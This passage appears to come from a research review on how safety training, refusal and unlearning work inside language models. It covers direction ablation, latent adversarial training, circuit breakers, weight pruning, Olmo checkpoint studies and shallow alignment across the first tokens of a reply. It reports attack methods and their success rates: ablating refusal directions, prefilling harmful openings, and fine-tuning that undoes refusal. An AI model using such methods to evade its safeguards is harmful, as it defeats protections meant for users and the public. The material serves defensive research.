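RMU's added vector masked the answers without removing them, although RMU appears to erase the most under the logit lens, which recovers almost nothing from its middle layers. Ablating one direction per layer restored all the accuracy lost under RMU, but only part of the accuracy lost under the other two methods. The ablated directions could not have supplied the answers, because the same few vectors were used for all 1,273 questions.

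NPO was the hardest to reverse, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. NPO also damaged general knowledge, which could make hazardous knowledge look less recoverable than it is. That damage probably does not explain why NPO was harder to reverse than DPO, since DPO damaged general knowledge even more. A little further training on unrelated text also brought back much of the hazardous knowledge under all three methods.

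Further training is hard to interpret as a test because the model could be relearning the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a method to avoid this problem. They count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would be the same, apart from random variation, if the fact had been different. For example, the weights should not depend on whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

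Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a large set of unrelated facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. Learning the date of one event does not reveal the date of another, so any improvement on the remaining facts must come from knowledge still in the weights. They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and raising the loss on the unwanted facts. With all three, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining.

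That ratio doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which is 36% of the original accuracy. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which keeps roughly 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing. Most of the knowledge was therefore still there, but somewhat less than 88% suggests.

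The results were different for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. RMU still left most of them recoverable, but recovery under the other two methods was below 35%, probably close to chance. Knowledge from pretraining may therefore be much harder to remove than knowledge added later, although only one dataset supports this.

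The test can also miss hidden knowledge if each fact is hidden in a different place, because uncovering some facts would not help uncover the others. To check this, Deeb and Roger stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and trained only the second half to hide some of them. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test worked even when the hiding was quite specific.

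Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, also found that training on loosely related material could reverse unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, shows that some tests add substantial new information to the model. That objection could also apply to training on loosely related material. It applies less to Deeb and Roger's test, which used unrelated facts, and not at all to ablating a direction, which involves no training.

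A forum post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, tested whether unlearning works through refusal. Of six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, only one had a refusal direction clean enough for the test. Ablating it reduced refusals from 98% to 0% but did not bring back the hazardous knowledge. Ablating the direction that separated this model from the original recovered 61% of the accuracy lost on that knowledge. In this model, at least, refusal and unlearning were separate mechanisms. Another of the six refused none of the harmful requests in the test, compared with 98% for the original model, so unlearning can also destroy refusal.

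The same post shows that multiple-choice scores overstate recovery. When the two RMU-type models wrote out their reasoning, it supported only 40% to 47% of the sampled answers that ablation had corrected. The rest had contradictory reasoning or text that didn't support the chosen option. But the reasoning also supported only about 60% of the answers that were already right before ablation. Much of the problem therefore came from damage to the models rather than from the recovery.

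Similarly, *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing one French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French but left its comprehension of French intact.

### Adversarial training in the middle layers

Adversarial training puts one optimisation inside another. For each harmful request, an inner search finds the change δ, up to a maximum size ε, that most increases the loss on the refusal. The outer training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway:

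minimise over weights: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(refusal | request, δ)

The search can alter the token embeddings before the first layer or, in *latent adversarial training* (LAT), the activations in a later layer. LAT can interfere with the model's internal signals without finding a prompt that would do so. Targeted LAT searches for changes that bring out a particular harmful behaviour.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found, contrary to their expectation, that training a model to refuse even when its usual signal is disrupted did not spread refusal over more directions. They trained two further versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one with altered embeddings and one with altered activations at the fourth layer. They then took the difference in activations between the harmful and harmless request in each of 100 pairs, and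 used singular value decomposition to measure how much of the variation lay along each main direction.

| Model | First direction | Second direction | Refusals after ablating the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

LAT concentrated about three quarters of the variation in two directions. Abbas and colleagues argue that this makes the refusal direction more precise, and so makes ablating it more effective. In support, ablating the LAT model's direction suppressed refusal better than ablating the other directions in all three models. The LAT model also resisted ablation of the original chat model's direction slightly better than ablation of its own.

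The explanation does not fit the figures very well. Most of the added concentration is in the second direction, which rose from 5% to 20%, while the first rose by only about 5 percentage points. If refusal now depends on two directions, ablating one should work less well. With 520 test requests, the confidence intervals for the LAT model and the original chat model also overlap, so LAT may not have made the model more vulnerable. The difference is clearer for the model trained on altered embeddings, which kept about twice as many refusals as either of the others.

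LAT did not seem to move refusal to another part of the network, since ablation worked best at layer 14 in all three models. In plots of the two main directions of variation, LAT brought harmful and harmless activations closer together, whereas Jain and colleagues' stronger methods moved them apart. These findings may not conflict, because a two-dimensional plot can miss a separation along another direction.

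### Circuit breakers

*Circuit breakers*, which Zou and others introduced in 2024, extend the approach of RMU from hazardous knowledge to harmful answers in general. In the main version, training pushes the activations on harmful text towards a right angle with the original ones:

loss on harmful text = max(0, cos(a′, a))

A second loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original, as in RMU. A commenter on Arditi and Chughtai's post questioned whether RMU counts as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal, and suggested that "circuit breaking" might be a better description. Arditi replied that refusal works like a classifier in front of the model, while unlearning and circuit breaking try to disable the harmful ability. On this view, a jailbreak that gets past the classifier should still fail if the harmful ability has been disabled.

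Łucki and colleagues consider this approach more promising than random noise, but as with RMU, a model could satisfy most of the objective by adding one large vector. In the earlier example, changing (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 20) lowers the cosine from 1 to about 0.11 but keeps the original information. Ablating the average difference between the original and trained models' activations, as Arditi and Chughtai did for RMU, would show whether real circuit breakers add such a vector.

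### What can be compared across methods

The DPO results come from different tasks. In the toxicity studies, base models learned to prefer one continuation of a Wikipedia sentence to another. Łucki and colleagues trained a chat model to refuse questions on hazardous topics, with the correct answer as the rejected response. Their version of DPO therefore lowered the probability of specific facts, which makes it closer to unlearning than ordinary safety tuning is.

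Jain and colleagues' comparison is the best controlled, because every method started from the same small model and used the same artificial data. But their form of unlearning acts on the model's output, so the comparison provides no evidence about RMU.

Łucki and colleagues compared RMU, NPO and DPO models that had the same starting model and roughly the same final accuracy on hazardous questions, but different training data. The RMU model was already published and had been trained on the benchmark's text collections, while the NPO and DPO models were trained on questions GPT-4 wrote. NPO's greater resistance to recovery could therefore come from the data as well as the objective.

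Abbas and colleagues started both kinds of adversarial training from the same chat model, but they did not train a comparison version for the same length of time without any interference, so the extra training alone might explain some of the differences from the original model. They also label the original model, Llama-2-Chat, "supervised", although Meta used RLHF as well as supervised tuning to make it safe.

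The studies also measure different outcomes, including toxicity, accuracy on hazardous questions and refusal rate, and a method that improves one may not improve the others. A fairer comparison would train one base model with each method on the same requests, stop when the models refuse equally often, and then measure both refusal and hazardous knowledge before and after the same ablations. Nguyen and colleagues did the first part by training the same base models with three methods.

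## How refusal develops from pretraining to the final checkpoint

Developers usually apply several training methods one after another. The Allen Institute publishes its Olmo models after each stage, so researchers can see when refusal appears and how later stages change it. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether answers are correct. The result is the final Instruct model.

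### A direction that appears early and matters more later

Labunets computed a refusal direction at each of these checkpoints and ablated it. The base model refused too rarely for ablation to make much difference, while all the later checkpoints refused nearly every harmful prompt before ablation. Ablation stopped some of the SFT checkpoint's refusals and considerably more in the DPO, RLVR and Instruct checkpoints.

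The direction itself barely turned after SFT, and its length stayed about the same. So did the *stable rank* of the activations, which measures how many directions they effectively spread over. To compute it, Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from the activation for each harmful prompt and stacked the results as the rows of a matrix. With σ₁, σ₂ and so on for the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest:

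stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

If every harmful prompt shifted the activation along the same line, the stable rank would be 1. A matrix with singular values of 10, 5 and 5 has an ordinary rank of 3 but a stable rank of (100 + 25 + 25) / 100 = 1.5. In the final model, sets of 60 prompts had stable ranks of around 1 to 3, so most of the shift lay along very few directions.

None of these three measurements explains why ablation works better after DPO. Du and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where ablation suppressed refusal far better in the Instruct version than in an SFT-only version. SFT may leave a model with several signals that can trigger refusal, and later training may make it depend more on one of them.

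The amount of training could also matter. When Labunets fine-tuned the Instruct model to refuse chemistry questions, ablation had its largest effect around when the refusal rate first peaked, and less effect as training continued. This is the opposite of the trend across the released checkpoints, but it shows that two models can refuse about equally often and still differ in how much ablation affects them.

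Labunets also tested where the direction might come from by giving the final model one small training step towards the first word of a refusal and recording how its activations moved. At a middle layer, the main axis of this movement had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Steps towards other kinds of answer moved the activations the opposite way. SFT could therefore create the direction through many such steps. But the test started from a model that already had the direction, so the same step in the base model would be better evidence.

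### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

A model that refuses can usually still write the harmful answer if something gets it past the refusal. Orgad and colleagues tested whether alignment training also changes this underlying ability. They collected harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of each model and scored every weight W much as Wei and colleagues had done for refusals, but kept the sign of the score:

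score = W × ∂L/∂W, with L = −log p(harmful answer)

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss L by roughly minus its score. For a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −2, the score is −1, so removing the weight should raise the loss by about 1 and make the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues took the weights with the most negative scores as candidates, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the remaining candidates to zero. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

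Orgad and colleagues used pruning to test whether harmful answers rely on the same weights as the model's other abilities. If they did, pruning could not reduce harmful answers without damaging the model. The researchers pruned different numbers of weights and recorded the largest drop in harmfulness for which accuracy on trivia questions fell by at most 5 percentage points. To get past refusal, they started each reply with the opening of a compliant answer. Within the accuracy limit, harmfulness fell by 92.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 47.5% in its pretrained version.

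Pruning random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Targeting factual knowledge instead reduced both factual accuracy and harmfulness, so the method cannot isolate every ability.

### Harmful answers across the Olmo 3 stages

The same test on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave these results, all within the 5-point budget:

| Checkpoint | Harmfulness removed | Refusal rate before and after pruning | Harmfulness removed, refusal disabled |
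|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 37.1% | 33%, 8% | not tested |
| Midtraining | 46.4% | 45%, 13% | not tested |
| Long documents | 70.4% | 50%, 58% | not tested |
| SFT | 82.4% | 46%, 96% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 79%, 99% | 83.1% |
| Final model | 99.1% | 87%, 99% | 72.8% |

Much of the rise in the second column comes from refusals, which count as harmless. Pruning made the SFT model refuse 96% of the time. For the last column, Orgad and colleagues first disabled refusal by pruning the weights behind it. The SFT model then lost only 38.5% of its harmfulness, about as much as the earliest checkpoint, whose pruned version rarely refused. SFT seems to have strengthened refusal without making harmful answers much easier to isolate.

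After DPO, pruning removed most of the harmfulness even with refusal disabled. With a budget of 10 points, it removed 38.5% of the harmfulness from the SFT model, 94.1% from the DPO model and 95.6% from the final model. The percentages are comparable because the three models had similar harmfulness scores before pruning, between 0.60 and 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An ordinary safety evaluation would barely detect this change. Ettinger and colleagues report scores on the Allen Institute's own safety benchmarks of 89.5 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 for the final model.

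Other model families complicate the link to alignment training. Pruning removed 93.5% of the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B's harmfulness, nearly as much as in its Instruct version, possibly because its pretraining data already contained refusals. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, lost 65.5% with refusal in place and only 12.2% with refusal disabled. This supports the view that instruction tuning alone is not enough. Model size also matters, since pruning could separate harmful answers from other abilities in the larger Qwen Instruct models but not in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

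### Whether alignment reorganises harmful capability

Olmo's response to pruning is evidence, at least after DPO, against the view that safety training only places a refusal gate in front of an unchanged network. If that were all it did, a model with the gate disabled should respond to pruning much as it did before safety training. This is roughly true of the SFT checkpoint, but not of the DPO checkpoint or the final model.

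With refusal disabled, the final Olmo model still scored 0.62 for harmfulness, against 0.70 for the earliest checkpoint, so it kept most of its harmful ability. The pruning result does not show that alignment moved this ability into a few weights. Orgad and colleagues note that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights stops working. The pruned weights might carry a signal that permits a harmful answer, while the rest of the network supplies its content.

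If there is such a signal, it is not confined to one place. Pruning the refusal weights in five to seven neighbouring layers disabled refusal about as well as pruning them throughout the model. No short range of layers was enough to disable harmful answers, and in two Qwen models even half the layers were not enough.

Some of the effect may still be refusal in another form. With refusal disabled, the pruned models often produced incoherent text, and one Llama example keeps repeating the phrase "we must not advise against providing this information", which reads like the remains of a refusal. Pruning also made Llama refuse 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%, so the pruned weights affect more than harmful content.

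The difference may also come from the harmful answers used to choose the weights, since each model generated its own. If DPO makes a model's answers more alike, the weights behind those answers may overlap more, which would make a compact set easier to find. Using one fixed set of harmful answers at every checkpoint would test this.

### What the last stretch of pretraining leaves behind

The Olmo sequence shows what happens after a given pretraining run, but not whether a different run would have led to a different result. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, varied only the end of pretraining. They took an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint from early in its training, after about 49 billion tokens, and made six copies. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text:

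- ordinary web text
- web text with a different quality filter
- discussions of values and of how AI models should behave
- safety text, with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text

All six then went through the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs. This DPO rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety, so refusal fell in every branch. Lu and colleagues measured the loss as *refusal erosion*, the refusal rate after SFT minus the rate after DPO. The table gives it in percentage points, averaged over three random seeds:

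| Harmful prompts | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

After SFT, the safety branch refused slightly less often than the web branch (88.2% against 89.5%), so a higher starting point does not explain why it refused more at the end. The safety branch also kept more of its refusal when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both branches learned to find greatest common divisors equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. In Pythia 1B, DPO lowered refusal by 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 points in the safety branch.

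Lu and colleagues compared the safety branch with each of the other five using Welch's t-test, which tests the difference between two averages without assuming that they vary equally across seeds. None of the five differences was significant after SFT (p-values from 0.069 to 0.456), but four were significant after DPO (p-values from 0.002 to 0.018). An analysis of variance, which compares variation between branches with variation between seeds, gave F = 3.3 after SFT and F = 16.4 after DPO.

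However, the branches were not quite identical after SFT. With six branches and three seeds, an F of 3.3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. At a threshold of 0.01, which allows for five comparisons, only the difference between safety text and web text remains significant after DPO. The seeds cover only SFT, DPO and evaluation, so these statistics leave out chance variation in the final stretch of pretraining.

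The content of the text mattered, but not only whether it was about safety. The branch trained on discussions of values had more explicit refusal language in its training text than the safety branch, but gained little protection. The branch trained on synthetic educational text was statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch (p = 0.59), which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from learning about harm.

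The order of the training data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on both filtered web text and safety text, in opposite orders. On AdvBench, refusal fell 2.6 points under DPO in the branch trained on the safety text last, compared with 12.7 points in the branch trained on it first.

These results suggest that a chat model's refusals depend on properties of the base model that its behaviour after SFT does not reveal. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that chat models built on the same base model fail on mostly the same jailbreaks. But the effect shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller part of pretraining. On the unfiltered test prompts, the advantage of safety text over web text fell from 9.1 points to 3.0 when the branches split at 504 billion tokens, and to about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point advantage varied by 4.5 points across seeds, so it could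 easily be zero. Such a short final stretch would probably make little difference to a model with a full-length pretraining run.

How the safety text changed the model internally is also unclear. DPO changed the weights of both branches by almost exactly the same amount, and a measurement along the refusal direction did not clearly distinguish them. The safety branch also refused harmless requests more often, so it seems to have kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognize what is harmful.

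### Starting safety data earlier or later

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety data first appeared. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced refusal examples and rewritten versions of harmful web pages at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. The models saw only safe text until then, and a fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

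With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. Among the base models, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. Starting earlier made it easier for a linear probe to separate safe from harmful text in the final layer, but the model with the clearest separation was not the safest. This is consistent with recognising harm and refusing being partly separate.

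Starting the safety data latest did not work best in every test. This does not contradict the finding that safety text works best at the end of pretraining, because Sam and colleagues continued the safety data until pretraining finished in all three models that received it. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so the effects of timing and amount are hard to separate.

### Why released checkpoints cannot isolate a cause

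Between two released checkpoints, the data and the training objective usually change together. In the Olmo 3 Instruct models, about 5% of the SFT prompts came from safety datasets, compared with about 10% of the DPO prompts. The answers also changed. Many DPO pairs contrast an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a much smaller Qwen model, so the rejected answer need not be harmful. The jump in the pruning results after DPO could come from the objective, the extra safety data, the new answers or more training. Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment would be needed to determine which.

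Ettinger and colleagues started the Instruct model's SFT from a version that had already learned to write out its reasoning, rather than directly from the base model. A change between the base and SFT checkpoints could therefore come from either round of training.

DPO always follows SFT in these models, so they also cannot show whether DPO alone would have the same effect. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, including some that skip both stages and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The paper lists their training domains as mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks, so these checkpoints could show whether such training changes refusal as a side effect, but not what rewarding refusal would do.

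To help separate the effect of DPO's objective from that of its data, researchers could train the SFT checkpoint on only the preferred answers from the DPO pairs, for as many steps as DPO used. If pruning then removed as much harmfulness as it does after DPO, the new data or the extra training would be enough to explain the change. If it removed much less, the comparison with rejected answers would be the more likely cause.

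## Why safety training acts mostly on the first tokens of a reply

Chat models tend to refuse in set phrases. On the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of replies from a chat version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that the models' safety depends mostly on these openings. On their account, safety training mainly teaches a model to begin a refusal, and the rest of the reply follows from what the base model had already learned. They called this *shallow safety alignment*.

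### Measuring the change token by token

Qi and colleagues paired each of the 330 HEx-PHI requests with a harmful answer that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. They gave a base model and its chat version the request x and the answer y, and compared the two models' predictions for each next token. At position k, the KL divergence is:

D(k) = Σ p(chat)(v | x, y before k) · log [p(chat)(v | x, y before k) / p(base)(v | x, y before k)]

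The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the chat model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.95 at the first position, and the base model gives it 0.10. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence is about 2.0. Twenty tokens into the harmful answer, the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.01, and the divergence would be only 0.004.

In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. When Qi and colleagues started the reply with part of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from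 near zero to over 50%.

The early peak is not specific to safety. Comparisons between base and chat models include everything that instruction tuning changed, and Minder and colleagues found that these models also differ most near the start of ordinary replies.

### Giving a base model the first words of a refusal

If the opening matters so much, starting a base model's reply with a refusal should make the model safer. Qi and colleagues tested this on base models with five refusal phrases. The table shows how often the replies were harmful for three of the phrases.

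| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Both models had evidently learned in pretraining that a refusal is seldom followed by instructions. Safety training could therefore prevent most harmful answers by changing only the models' predictions for the first few tokens.

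But the experimenters decided when to supply the refusal opening. A base model given "I am unable" would presumably decline even to explain how to bake a cake, so safety training also has to make the opening depend on the request.

### Why later tokens teach the model less about refusing

In supervised training, a token of the written refusal with probability p has a loss of −log p, and the push on its score is 1 − p, so a token that the model already expects teaches it almost nothing. Here are some invented probabilities for a base model reading a refusal:

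| Token | Base probability | Loss | Push (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| cannot | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| help | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| that | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The first two tokens account for 87% of the loss. If training raises the probability of each to 90% and leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged, the probability of the whole sentence rises from about 0.5% to 42%.

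*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* states this idea as a theorem. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, those tokens' contribution to the gradient shrinks with the square root of ε, in both supervised tuning and DPO. The paper also measured these probabilities in two Llama base models, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions and levelled off at around 0.5.

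That is far from the near-certainty the theorem assumes. At ε = 0.5, its bound is no tighter than one that holds for any set of probabilities. The later tokens of a 300-token refusal would also have a much larger total loss than the first few. So the model does learn something from them, though probably more about how to word a refusal than about whether to refuse.

The training data also contains few examples of refusing halfway through a harmful answer because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people who write example replies don't normally do this. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning for the reward model to penalise. In the extreme case, a model could give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 and all the later ones a probability of 1. The whole answer would have a probability of 0, so training would have nothing left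 to correct.

### Two other explanations

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, explains the pattern through harm instead of predictability. Let h be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its tokens up to position t. The training signal from position t is then an average covariance:

gradient from position t = E[Cov(h, ∇ log p(token at t | earlier tokens))]

If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. Suppose the first token is equally likely to lead to an expected harm of 0.9 or 0.1, so the standard deviation is 0.4. If a later token is equally likely to lead to 0.88 or 0.92, the standard deviation is 0.02, and the upper limit on the gradient is 20 times smaller. Young defines the *harm horizon* as the point after which no token can affect the harm, and concludes that longer training or better optimisation cannot make standard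 alignment affect tokens beyond it.

The conclusion holds only if the first tokens determine whether a reply is harmful. If a model sometimes stops partway through a harmful answer, later tokens also affect the outcome and receive a training signal. Young also notes that all positions share the same weights, so training on the first tokens can change later predictions in ways unrelated to harm. A high KL divergence late in a reply is therefore not enough to show that safety training taught the model to avoid harm beyond the first tokens. A better test is how often the model returns to refusing after it has begun a harmful answer.

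Bach and colleagues instead attribute the effect to position itself. They argue that later tokens depend on longer chains of context, which dilutes the gradient, while early tokens also receive a signal from every later prediction. This is hard to reconcile with how transformers learn, because the loss at every position passes back through the same layers and adjusts the same weights, and pretraining teaches models to predict late tokens well.

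Bach and colleagues count the tokens that have a higher probability under the base model than under the chat model, and treat them as a sign of unfinished learning. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words. But probabilities sum to one, so any two models with different probabilities will have such tokens. On harmful prompts, the count was also higher at the start of the reply (45) than later (35), although training should be most complete at the start.

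Their intervention is more informative. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its reply, they lowered the score of each token that the base model scored higher, in proportion to the gap between the two models' scores. The success rate of attacks that supply a short harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most general benchmark scores barely changed. Because the method only amplifies existing differences, the chat model probably still favours safer tokens a few tokens into a harmful answer, but too weakly to stop that answer. That counts against a sharp harm horizon. However, the intervention moved the model's predictions very far from the base model's, and some of the replies may have been harmless only because they were incoherent.

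### The template tokens before the reply

Before a chat model writes its first word, it processes template tokens that sit between the request and the reply. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied these tokens in six Gemma, Llama and Mistral chat models. They matched harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and measured how each attention head distributed its attention from the last input position. Some heads consistently attended less to the request and more to the template when the request was harmful.

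To see whether this mattered, Leong and colleagues copied activations from a harmless request into the model as it processed a harmful one. Copying them at the template positions made the model much more likely to start complying than copying them at the request's positions. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that, over the same few tokens, activations shift from clustering by whether the request is harmful to clustering by whether the model refuses. But the copied activations replace information about harm as well as any decision to refuse, so the test can't show which of the two the template positions hold.

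Leong and colleagues also found that harmfulness probes trained on template tokens could detect harmful content while the model was writing its reply. They used the probes to decide when to steer the model back towards safety, which significantly reduced the success of attacks. The model therefore still represents harm in the middle of a reply, but it seems to lack training to act on that information at that point.

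### Training models to recover from a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues tried to supply this training with examples in which a reply starts to give a harmful answer, then abruptly refuses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal r and a harmful answer h. Half the time the refusal came first, and half the time it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained the model to repeat its original answers to ordinary requests:

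loss = 0.2 × E[−log p(r | request, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × E[−log p(original answer | ordinary request)]

This raised the KL divergence from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers. It also made several kinds of attack less successful:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised jailbreak text (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
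| Varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Helpfulness fell slightly. A judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* compares recovery training with a control, which was further training on ordinary refusals alone. Harmful openings of 50 tokens still succeeded 80.4% of the time after the control training, compared with 9.0% after recovery training, so the improvement came from the recovery examples and not just from the extra safety data.

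But the protection was weaker when harmful text appeared at other points in the reply, even after the model had begun to refuse. These attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time. The paper's own method trains the model to recover from the points where it is most likely to continue the harmful text. This cut their success rate to 3.4% and left the rate for harmful openings about the same, at 11.0%. In Gemma 2 9B, though, harmful openings succeeded more often than with ordinary recovery training (18.1% against 13.5%).

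Young's analysis suggests why recovery gets harder further into a harmful answer. In this theory, a reward for recovering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the model will start to refuse. If the base model has a 1% chance of refusing, adding 5 to the log-odds raises it to 60%. From 0.01%, the same reward raises it to only about 1.5%. Young also notes that stopping midway may sometimes be worse than finishing an answer and adding context.

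Fine-tuning can still weaken refusal after recovery training. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the improved model on harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to 55.2% of test requests, compared with 88.9% for the original chat model.

### Limiting changes to the first tokens

The other remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed protects a chat model while someone trains it further. It multiplies each token's usual gradient by a weight:

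weight = 2σ(β · log [p(original) / p(new)])

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and p(original) and p(new) are the token's probabilities before and during the new training. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. When the token's probability has risen tenfold, the weight is 0.02 for β = 2 but 0.89 for β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

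After training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 4.6% of test requests under this constraint, which mainly protects the first tokens, compared with 88.9% without it. With β = 0.1 on every token, the figure was 86.2%. These two constrained runs differed only in β on the first five tokens, which is the best causal evidence that those tokens largely determine whether refusal survives. With β = 2 on every token, the figure was only 0.5%, but the model learned new tasks less well. It scored 92.6% on writing database queries, compared with 98.5% for the version that mainly protected the first tokens, and 42.5% on summarising dialogues, compared with 50.1%. On school mathematics, it scored 2.1%, compared with 37.4% for the other version and 25.5% before training on the task.

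The constraint also depends on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this warm-up, the 4.6% rose to 29.1%, and the rate on another harmful dataset rose from 8.1% to 69.6%. On harmless data, the warm-up accounted for nearly all of the protection. Training on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers to 23.4%, but only to 3.8% with the warm-up alone and 3.2% with both the warm-up and the constraint. The method protects only models whose trainer chooses to use it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could use it, but nothing forces someone who has downloaded the weights to do so.

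### Protecting particular words, and moving the decision

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, constrain particular tokens throughout the reply instead of every token in the first few positions. They looked for tokens to which Qwen2.5-7B's chat version assigns a higher probability than its base version does when replying to harmful requests. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Making the top 50 more likely throughout the reply cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens had no such effect.

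Wang and colleagues conclude that safety depends strongly on these tokens. But blocking all 50 tokens raised the rate of harmful replies only to 41.5%, so the model could evidently still avoid harm using different words. Their training method keeps the probabilities of these tokens close to the original chat model's and leaves other tokens mostly unconstrained. In tests on four models with up to 10% harmful training data, attacks still succeeded 13.5% to 29.5% of the time on HarmBench, and task accuracy was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

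Training models to reason is another way to spread safety training beyond the first words of a reply. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) uses "shallow" to describe refusals that involve no real reasoning about the request, which is a different problem from safety training that acts on only a few tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a KL divergence that is high throughout the reply on safety prompts but low on general prompts. By Young's argument, some of the changes behind that divergence could still have no effect on safety.

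*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request and commit to a decision before it replies. The divergence caused by training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. When the decision was overwritten, replies became safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. Safety in this model still depends heavily on a few tokens, but they now come after the assessment.

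## Why further training can undo refusal so easily

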